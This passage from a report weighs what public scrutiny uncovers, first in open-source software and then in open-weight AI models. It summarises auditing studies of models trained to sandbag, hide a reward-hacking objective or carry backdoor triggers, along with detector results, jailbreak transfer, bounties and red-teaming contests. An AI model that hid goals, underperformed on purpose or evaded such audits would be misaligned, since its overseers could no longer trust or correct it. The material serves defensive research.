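Researchers can also compare parts of a single program, which reduces the effect of differences between projects. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, using change logs to count the developers who had worked on each file. It tested Linus's law against the rival idea that having too many developers makes code less secure. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (Millar, 2022) reports that, in this study, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

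This large difference is more informative about writing code than about checking it. The log doesn't record people who review a file without changing it, and people who change a file may not have reviewed the rest of it. Files with many developers also tend to be long, central to the program and frequently changed, which gives flaws more chances to get in. Detection bias remains even within one program, because people who work on a file may notice old flaws in it. The study does show that having many contributors doesn't guarantee safe code.

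### How long flaws survive

The number of vulnerabilities found depends heavily on how hard people search, but the age of a flaw when it is fixed should depend on this less. If twice as many people search and find twice as many flaws, the count doubles but the average age may hardly move. Alexopoulos, who had earlier studied Debian, used this idea with Brack and other colleagues in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 popular open-source projects and used each project's history to estimate when each flaw was introduced. When they tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, it overestimated the flaws' age by 117 days on average, compared with a true average of 1,248 days.

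The average flaw had been in the code for about four years. Many flaws went unnoticed for years even in projects that millions of people depend on. The average was 2.1 years for Chromium (the code behind Google's Chrome browser), 4.7 for the Linux kernel, 7.1 for OpenSSL (which encrypts internet traffic), and 8.7 for tcpdump (a tool for inspecting network traffic).

GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) also estimated that flaws went undetected for about four years on average, across a much wider range of packages. Schneier cited this as support for his warning. However, GitHub noted that its method probably overstates the time. Security notices often list every version up to a certain one as affected, and GitHub counted from the oldest of those versions even if the flaw first appeared in a later one.

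The average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. A more encouraging explanation is that developers were adding few new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, but that should have gradually changed the shape of the age distribution, and the researchers found no such change.

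More encouragingly, the lines of code that contained vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code as a whole, and in Chromium the gap was widening. This suggests that code becomes less vulnerable as it ages. But the age of flaws also closely follows the age of the code, so the low average age of Chromium's flaws may be due as much to frequent rewriting as to good testing.

Even this measure has some detection bias, because the average leaves out undiscovered flaws, however many an obscure package may have. All 11 projects were popular, so the study can't show whether flaws survive longer in neglected ones. A long average can also result from recent scrutiny, because people who search an old program will find old flaws. This probably explains part of OpenSSL's seven-year average.

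### Heartbleed as a test of scrutiny

The best test would be to suddenly increase the scrutiny of one program and watch what happens. Something close to this happened to OpenSSL on 7 April 2014, when Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private keys and passwords over the internet, became public. By one estimate, it affected between 24 and 55 per cent of the popular websites that used encryption. More than a billion new Android devices came with OpenSSL that year.

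Walden (2020) reports in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* that OpenSSL at the time had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had almost 1,500 unresolved issues. It was one of the most widely used pieces of software in the world, but its popularity had brought it very little of the attention that Linus's law requires.

After Heartbleed, the number of reported vulnerabilities shot up and then fell again. Walden's severity scores are on a scale from 0 to 10.

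| Period | Reported vulnerabilities | Per year | Average severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2014 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

Walden's text gives 66 vulnerabilities before Heartbleed instead of 64, probably because that count runs to the day of the announcement and so includes the first months of 2014. The average of 4.0 a year is a little misleading, because it covers 16 years but OpenSSL only began recording vulnerabilities in 2002. The average was 7.0 a year in the four years before Heartbleed.

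Of the 91 vulnerabilities reported from 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already there when the project's record looked fairly good, and reports multiplied once people looked for flaws. This is an example of detection bias in a very popular program. Walden concludes that a low number of known vulnerabilities may only mean that a project makes little effort to find them.

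The figure of five is weaker evidence that the new code was good. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws in OpenSSL lasted about seven years on average and that their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. At that rate, by the end of 2016 people would have found only about a third of the flaws introduced in April 2014, and a smaller share of those introduced later.

The fall in reports after 2016 fits the theory that scrutiny can leave fewer flaws to find. The rate returned to about its level just before Heartbleed, even though the project was now testing its code much more thoroughly. The remaining vulnerabilities were also less severe. Interest may have faded after the crisis, but automated testing continued, so fading interest is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

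The contribution of public scrutiny to the improvement is harder to isolate, because the project gained money and staff at the same time. The Linux Foundation set up a fund that paid for two full-time developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to 15 members. They made code review compulsory, deleted outdated features and cut about 11 per cent of the code. The number of changes per month more than tripled.

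The number of people contributing code also grew, from 51 before Heartbleed to 554 in the years after, although 331 of the 554 made only one change. But there is little sign that casual readers found most of the flaws. Only 16 vulnerability reports include the method used to find the flaw, and in all 16 it was fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. One report includes the name of the team that carried out the paid audit.

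Walden's study didn't compare OpenSSL with a similar library that had no crisis, so it can't separate the effects of attention, money and better tools, but it suggests that they work together. OpenSSL's code was public for 15 years before Heartbleed, but large numbers of flaws came to light only when people also had time to search for them, answer reports and make repairs. An open-weight model with millions of downloads could be in the same position as OpenSSL in 2013 if few of its users test it and nobody is responsible for fixing the flaws they find.

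Popularity did help with one of the later steps, installing the repair. Walden cites research showing that the 100 most visited websites installed the Heartbleed repair within 48 hours, while less popular sites took longer even though the repair was available to everyone.

### What AI bug-finding changes

Language models can now read code that no person has ever reviewed. A 2026 post on the Open Source Security blog reported that people using them to search for vulnerabilities were finding some everywhere they looked, in large and small projects alike. Even weak models were finding flaws. One example was curl, a widely used data-transfer program, which was receiving many good AI-generated reports even though its code is of unusually high quality.

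The reports from curl suggest that even long and competent scrutiny leaves flaws behind. In OpenBSD, too, dozens of original flaws probably remained after more than seven years of careful work. A flaw that a model finds may therefore be one that many people looked for and missed, so the blogger goes too far in inferring that nobody had really been looking at open-source code. Much of the evidence for that inference is also second-hand, from conversations, and the blogger had tried the method on only a few test projects.

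AI could make it much easier to learn whether popular or obscure packages have more flaws, which we can't tell just from finding flaws in both. Researchers could pick packages of each kind at random, use the same amount of computing per thousand lines of code and have experts confirm the results. In the invented example above, a tool that found half the flaws in both groups would find them in 15 per cent of popular packages and 30 per cent of obscure ones, so it would still rank the groups correctly. Ruohonen and Ramadan doubt the value of random samples because 99.8 per cent of PHP packages have no reported vulnerability, but that objection doesn't apply when researchers search the packages themselves instead of relying on reports. The comparison still wouldn't be entirely fair, since a model may have seen more of the popular code in training.

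Outside such experiments, whoever pays for the computing decides which packages the models scan. If companies mostly scan the packages they consider important, AI will generate even more vulnerability reports about popular software, as paid audits already do.

Attackers can use the same models. Obscurity used to protect packages somewhat, because an expert could spend weeks on one and gain access to only a few computers. When searching for vulnerabilities takes little effort, an attacker trying to break into one company can examine every minor package it uses. The maintainers of those packages can run the same search, but many won't, and some packages no longer have a maintainer.

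Experience with fuzzing, an earlier automated way to find flaws, is a reason for caution about how quickly AI will make software safer. Fuzzing became common in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of fixed flaws to rise at first, as fuzzers exposed many old ones, and then fall as fuzzers caught new ones soon after they appeared. They saw neither change in the Linux kernel, even for memory errors, which fuzzers are especially good at finding. If AI tools are more effective, the same kind of data should show that rise and fall over the next few years.

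Before then, maintainers' capacity to fix vulnerabilities may limit the benefit. Wordfence found that about 35 per cent of the WordPress vulnerabilities from 2024 still had no patch in 2025, and AI-written reports have begun to strain some bug bounty programmes. A maintainer has to check each report, write a fix, publish a warning and often coordinate with other projects. The Open Source Security post predicts that many unpaid maintainers will quit when thousands of valid reports arrive. OpenSSL handled its 91 vulnerabilities with four newly funded full-time developers, but very few obscure packages are likely to get funding for even one.

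## What can outsiders find with the weights that they could not find without them?

People who download an open-weight model can run tests that customers of a hosted model usually can't, although they won't find a faulty line of code that explains why the model misbehaves. Researchers have begun to measure how much these tests reveal.

Auditors have black-box access if they can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine and change what happens inside it, which allows much more scrutiny, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Anyone who downloads a model can do the following:

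- Read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Testers can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to recognise activations that go with false answers, for example.
- Compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Gradients can guide a search for failures that would otherwise rely on trial and error.
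- Train the model further, to see whether its safeguards survive or a hidden ability appears.
- Repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. A company can change a hosted model between two tests without telling anyone.

Running a model yourself also gives you full control over the text it receives. A chat service normally lets customers write only their own messages. With the weights, a tester can write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, have it write the user's next message, or drop the chat format. Researchers usually call these methods black-box because they involve only text, but Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that some of them need access that hosted models don't normally offer.

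Companies can also grant some of this access without releasing the weights. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune some of its closed models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasises the advantage of black-box tests, which show how the system behaves in practice and don't require an auditor to understand how it works inside.

### Why weights are not like source code

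Software companies often keep their source code secret and distribute only the compiled program, but analysts can still work out what the program does by reverse engineering it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) argues that we have almost no ability to do this with a language model, even when its weights are public. A reader cannot tell from any single weight what the model will do, and researchers are still developing ways to interpret large groups of them.

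One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often give these features names, such as "quantity" or "music". But a feature that is correlated with a behaviour may not cause it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models trained to switch from English to French or German when a fixed trigger appeared. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers could suppress the switch by removing certain other features.

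Without the training data, outsiders also have trouble working out why a model behaves as it does. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders who have only the weights can do little more than guess. By contrast, people who find a bug in open-source software can often work out why it occurs and how to prevent it.

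### Searching for planted secrets

Researchers measure how much different kinds of access help by training a model to have a secret and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to hide that objective. They then asked four teams that had not been told the objective to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but that asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

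This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. A team may also succeed through greater skill or luck. The game included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have raised false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared two models that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and three that did not sandbag. The red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

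The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors struggled to decide which warnings to trust.

The auditors then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing every model. Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models had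 it. These results come from one team of auditors, so they are a poor guide to how often other teams would succeed.

Automated auditors allow many more trials. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. White-box tools usually improved its guesses, but writing the start of the trained model's answer worked better, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the three settings. When a model refuses to answer, it may not need to use the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of the secret.

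An earlier draft of that study made one of the secrets look much easier to find with white-box tools because the researchers had trained some of the models on little besides the secret, which left unusually strong traces in their activations. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat, the white-box tools' advantage shrank. Most such experiments may have a milder version of this problem, because a secret added by brief fine-tuning is probably easier to see than one that develops during long training.

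AuditBench is the largest of these comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

| Tool given to the agent, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
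| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the versions that were easiest to audit. On versions with stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Changing the activations to make the models more honest was harmful overall, because the altered models often confessed to things they hadn't done and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

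The agent also made poor use of the evidence it had. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some of the shortfall may therefore disappear as agents improve. However, AuditBench can't show how many false alarms agents would raise, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour.

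These experiments suggest that white-box tools, which look inside the model, currently add less than one might expect. The weights can still help auditors, because several of the most successful text-only methods need the control over text that people get by running a model themselves. A company hosting a closed model can refuse to provide that control.

### Why backdoors are harder to find

Unlike flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation, a backdoor may never show up unless the auditor happens to type its trigger. Lamerton and Roger built an especially difficult case by training three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. In test conversations where a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act about 70 per cent of the time. It almost never did so in other conversations.

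Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, including the methods that did well in AuditBench. They found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the favouritism. When the auditor did know the politician, success rates ranged from zero to 17 per cent, depending on the model and technique. The study shows that black-box audits can fail badly, but it doesn't show that the weights would have helped, because it didn't test white-box tools.

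Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, although it made more mistakes as their share fell. But most open-weight releases leave out the training data. Poisoned examples would also be much harder to find in the data for a model's first round of training. According to research cited by Lamerton and Roger, about 250 poisoned documents in that data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model with up to 13 billion weights.

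Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs the weights but not the training data. It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

1. The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word, treats the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less varied.
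2. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that someone used to plant the backdoor. Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message, they may reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger.
3. Part of a trigger, or a slightly wrong version of it, often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to guess it exactly.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how well they match these signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, where the trigger led to a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

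Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner has a low false-alarm rate. Even if it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models, it would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. On a site as large as Hugging Face, even a much lower rate could make most alarms false. Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. It would flag about 88 of the backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

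Attackers may also be able to evade the scanner by violating its assumptions. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that backdoors with varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that attackers could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, which would weaken the third sign. The models in the test had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models.

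An approximate search may help when investigators cannot find the exact trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) identified phrases about deployment for a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran the TrojAI programme. Teams built backdoor detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The evaluators measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

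One detector, BAIT, scored a perfect 1.00 on the programme's language models. A backdoored model has learned its planted answer as a unit, so once the first word of that answer appears, the model predicts the rest with unusual confidence, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each possible first word and looks for an answer that the model predicts this confidently. In a wider test on 125 models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

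These backdoors were unusually reliable, because the evaluators had included only those that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. They later tested four teams' best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. An attacker whose model has thousands of users may be content with a backdoor that works only occasionally. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, however, most detectors had performed about as well on less reliable backdoors.

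Reese and colleagues also found that detectors were often tuned too closely to the models they were trained on. Some clean models had "natural" trojans, weaknesses that looked like planted ones but came by accident from the training data. A detector that flags such a model may have found a real flaw, but the result isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

### Do open weights make poisoning easier or harder to detect?

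In July 2026, the code-security company Semgrep argued that nobody can reliably detect backdoors in AI models, whether someone plants them in the original training data or in a modified copy. It called for independent auditors and for records of where models and their data come from. The security company AISLE reports in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that one person with a single graphics processor could produce backdoored copies of open models.

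The security blog flyingpenguin replied in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* that detection methods need access, which open weights provide. People who download a model can check its hash to avoid malicious copies, but customers of a hosted model cannot. As an example, the post says Anthropic admitted making three unannounced changes that affected Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour in April 2026.

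flyingpenguin is right that the weights make more kinds of detection possible, though its point about access is too strong if it means access to the weights. BAIT's developers also tested it on three closed OpenAI models in which they had planted backdoors through the company's fine-tuning service. And checking the hash can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, nor does it help someone who deliberately chooses an unfamiliar derivative.

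The post's best evidence is a set of probes from Anthropic that detected backdoored behaviour in test models with an AUC above 0.99. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that detecting when a backdoor is about to act is a different problem from finding its trigger. The probes address the first problem, so they could warn a company while its model is in use. Someone inspecting a downloaded model without the trigger, however, may never see the activations that the probes detect. Lamerton and Roger add that the probes might not work on models trained to evade them.

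Semgrep is therefore right about reliability. It also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring while detection is so weak, just as a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that an unexamined software package is safe.

Both sides want records of a model's origins and independent checks, so they agree more than the titles of their posts suggest. flyingpenguin suggests that outsiders could retrain a model from verified data and compare the result. This would require the developer to publish the data, and few outsiders could afford to retrain the largest models.

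### What attackers gain from the same access

Attackers can also download the weights and use them to search for jailbreaks more efficiently than they could through a chat service. In Anderson's terms, the question is whether defenders gain more from this access than attackers do, and none of the auditing experiments measured this.

Researchers have found jailbreaks on open models that also worked on closed ones, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). An attacker can therefore practise on an open model, where the closed model's developer cannot see the attempts, and use the hosted service only at the end.

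*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested all 380 source-target pairings of 20 open-weight models from three families. Jailbreaks carried over more readily between models that processed text in similar ways, and no pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Strong jailbreaks also carried over between some less similar models. Derivatives are an obvious concern because they usually start out almost identical to their base model.

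Defenders can also learn from this overlap. When researchers publish a jailbreak for an open model, developers of other models can test it on their own systems, and *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* investigates whether small models could help screen prompts for larger ones. But developers can't use a jailbreak that others find until it is shared with them, whereas an attacker who finds one can use it immediately.

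## What do bug bounties and public contests find, and what changes afterwards?

A bug bounty programme pays people for each new flaw they report that meets its rules. The payment gives them a reason to report a flaw so that it can be repaired, rather than keep it secret or sell it to an attacker. Software companies have used bug bounties long enough for researchers to see what attracts people to a programme and what makes them leave. Companies and governments have also held public red-teaming contests for AI models, in which hundreds or thousands of people compete for prizes by attacking the same models over a few days or weeks.

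### Why bug hunters move on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that hosts bug bounties for other organisations. The number of rewarded bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. This may overstate what each extra person adds, since programmes with many easy bugs or generous rewards attract more people.

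Within one programme, each researcher soon ran into diminishing returns. The total reward a researcher had earned by the kth bug rose as k^1.40, so later bugs tended to pay more, but the chance of finding a kth bug fell as k^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it fell as k^−0.45, and at the tenth bug it was about 35 per cent of its value at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19. A researcher who has found a few bugs in one programme therefore does better to move to another.

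Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each researcher has particular skills and ways of thinking, finds the bugs that suit them, and then struggles to find more. This fits Anderson's observation that a program can seem reliable until a second person tests it. The explanation also suggests that a developer can't replace a varied crowd by hiring the few people who have found the most bugs.

New programmes got most of the attention. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, so the weekly number after 40 weeks was about 40 per cent of the number after four. Some of the decline came from competition, as each new programme was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme in the month it opened. Flaws may also have been running out, but Maillart and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes because they had no record of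 how long people spent searching.

Programmes with higher average rewards received more reports, and so did those run by organisations with busier websites. Reporting a flaw to a famous company helps a researcher's career. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and uploads it can offer neither money nor prestige, and bug hunters always have a newer or better-paid programme to turn to. This supports the first half of the hypothesis about little-known derivatives, that few people attack them in order to report flaws, but it doesn't show whether they are also more vulnerable.

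### More reports than anyone can check

Several open-source projects stopped paying bug bounties in 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions at the end of March, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. InfoWorld reports that Node.js, a widely used platform for web applications, relied on that money and stopped paying rewards, though its team still accepts reports. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because it was receiving so many baseless AI-generated reports.

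Google paid bug hunters a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. But on 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had warned in March about AI-generated reports of imaginary or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

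The suspension is narrower than some headlines suggest. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and sends flaws closely linked to its AI products to a separate programme (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Poireault writes that the suspension lasts until 2027, but Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year, and the programme may not reopen then.

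Most of the reports Google received were wrong but still had to be checked, whereas the Open Source Security blog predicted that thousands of valid reports would overwhelm volunteers. Suppose that one report in 50 describes a real flaw and that each report takes an hour to check. Reviewers then spend 50 hours checking reports for each real flaw they find, before anybody starts to repair it. AI tools have made reports much easier to write, and unless checking becomes easier too, a larger crowd can slow repairs down.

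Google now points researchers to its other bounties and to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to the code. A patch needs checking, as a bug report does, but it includes a proposed fix. Language models have no obvious equivalent, because an outsider who finds a jailbreak can't send the developer a few corrected lines.

### Who pays for flaws in AI models?

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared the bounties of seven AI developers. DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.AI), two of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, had none, and neither did xAI. Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract a model's training data. Google paid for several kinds of attack but excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI had given safety researchers early access to its models without announcing any payment. Only Anthropic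 paid for jailbreaks, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. The comparison didn't include Alibaba, whose Qwen models lead the download counts.

The bounties for closed models have since grown. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a new programme just for AI. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Google's top reward at $20,000 and Anthropic's at $35,000. Google still doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

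OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for its products in March. It pays, for example, for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on biological risks into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Since late July, this programme has covered only GPT-5.6, which OpenAI hosts. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

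According to the forum post, OpenAI had rewarded only six safety reports, with an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six rewards may cover only a few months. The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Without figures for how many people searched and how many reports OpenAI rejected, the count is as hard to interpret as a short list of vulnerabilities in a software package.

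Companies seem to pay mainly for flaws they know how to fix. For reports outside its listed categories, OpenAI asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to the forum post, OpenAI excludes reports of models producing forbidden content because ordinary security fixes don't solve that problem. Anthropic does pay for jailbreaks, but to test the filters around its models, and it can update those filters for every customer at once. A developer of open-weight models benefits less from paying for such tests, because people who download the weights can switch the filters off.

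Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a bounty programme called 0DIN that covers open models. It pays up to $15,000 for flaws in generative AI, including up to $5,000 for a jailbreak. Under the terms updated on 2 October 2026, affected models can be "commercial and/or open source", and Meta is among the eligible developers. But models "should be commonly used", and a flaw must affect the latest generation. A flaw in a popular new open-weight model can therefore earn a reward, but one in an obscure derivative probably would not, and neither would one found only in last year's version, even if many people still run it.

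0DIN's rules for publishing flaws also suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. After agreeing terms with the finder, 0DIN tries to contact the model's developer, who can ask for the full report. 0DIN publishes the details once it decides the flaw no longer has much effect on "mainstream models". By then, customers of a hosted model will usually have the repaired version, but people with an old download may not.

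### Three targets for the public

Public contests leave a fuller record than bounties, which usually reveal little about what happens to a report after the finder is paid. The table covers three contests and a follow-up to one of them.

| Contest | Participants | Prize money | Results | Reported change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo at DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | $7,400 paid | 200 reports | New documentation |
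| gpt-oss-20b on Kaggle, August 2025 | Over 5,900 | $500,000 | Over 600 entries | No repair reported |
| UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models | New benchmark |
| Gray Swan follow-up, published in 2026 | 464 | $40,000 | 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models | New benchmark, and attack data for developers |

The number of reports on OLMo can't be compared with the number of successful attacks in the Gray Swan contests, because a report on OLMo was supposed to show a general weakness, while a successful attack in the contests could be a single prompt.

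### OLMo and the trouble with single jailbreaks

The Allen Institute for AI let visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference attack its OLMo model for two days. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the point of view of the panel that judged the visitors' reports.

The organisers deliberately wrote a model card that promised more than OLMo could deliver. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. Each report had to show that the problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

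Many participants instead submitted a single prompt that had made OLMo produce something harmful. The panel sent most reports back, most often because they gave one example of a known kind of failure. Language models behave somewhat unpredictably, and their developers expect some harmful requests to get through. If a developer says that a filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests, one prompt that gets past it may be among the other 5 per cent. But if somebody rewrites 100 harmful requests as scenes from a novel and 60 get through, the filter has a weakness that the developer's figure doesn't reflect.

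This rule frustrated participants used to software bounties, where one working exploit is enough. On the first day, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. But people can mass-produce jailbreaks, and so many arrived that by the evening the panel had stopped accepting single jailbreaks for the $50 reward. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected single prompts, then earned some of the $50 rewards, and was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying. After several talks with the panel, the engineer learned to gather the stronger evidence and won $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid.

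The panel had the same difficulty as Google's reviewers. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Some participants made claims that their own data contradicted. The panel could discover this because the system had recorded every prompt and answer.

The remedy was new documentation because the contest defined a flaw as behaviour that contradicted OLMo's model card. A developer can resolve such a contradiction by changing either the model or the card, and the panel's task was to decide on changes to the card. One participant pointed out that the card seemed to support using OLMo for legal advice, then showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The panel changed the card to rule out this use.

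McGregor and colleagues argue that the change makes harm much less likely among responsible users. It may help a company that reads the card before building a legal chatbot. But the weights stayed the same, so OLMo would still give bad legal advice to anyone who asked, and a malicious user has no reason to follow a model card.

The contest also exposed a problem in the software around the model. A separate model, WildGuard, screened the conversations. When it detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier than a fixed refusal would have, and the panel discovered the problem only while processing the reports. A company that hosts OLMo can correct such a setting for all its users.

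Participants found jailbreaks that the safety team hadn't accounted for. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit, but didn't test them. Such a benefit would support the weaker form of the claim about scrutiny, that attacks on one model help its successor.

OLMo's unusual openness contributed little to these results. The 495 participants had two days and mostly did black-box testing. Most of the accepted reports came from people typing into a web page, much as they would with a closed model. Participants had no tools for automated attacks or gradient-based searches, which McGregor and colleagues list among the tools that would improve future events.

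### Half a million dollars for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI set up its contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It asked for previously unreported kinds of vulnerability, with examples including deception, deliberately poor performance on tests and leaks of private data. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the invitation but noted that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them.

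The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). A top-20 team from MCML, a German research centre, studied ways around safety training that relies on the model's reasoning. gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, and several entries attacked this step.

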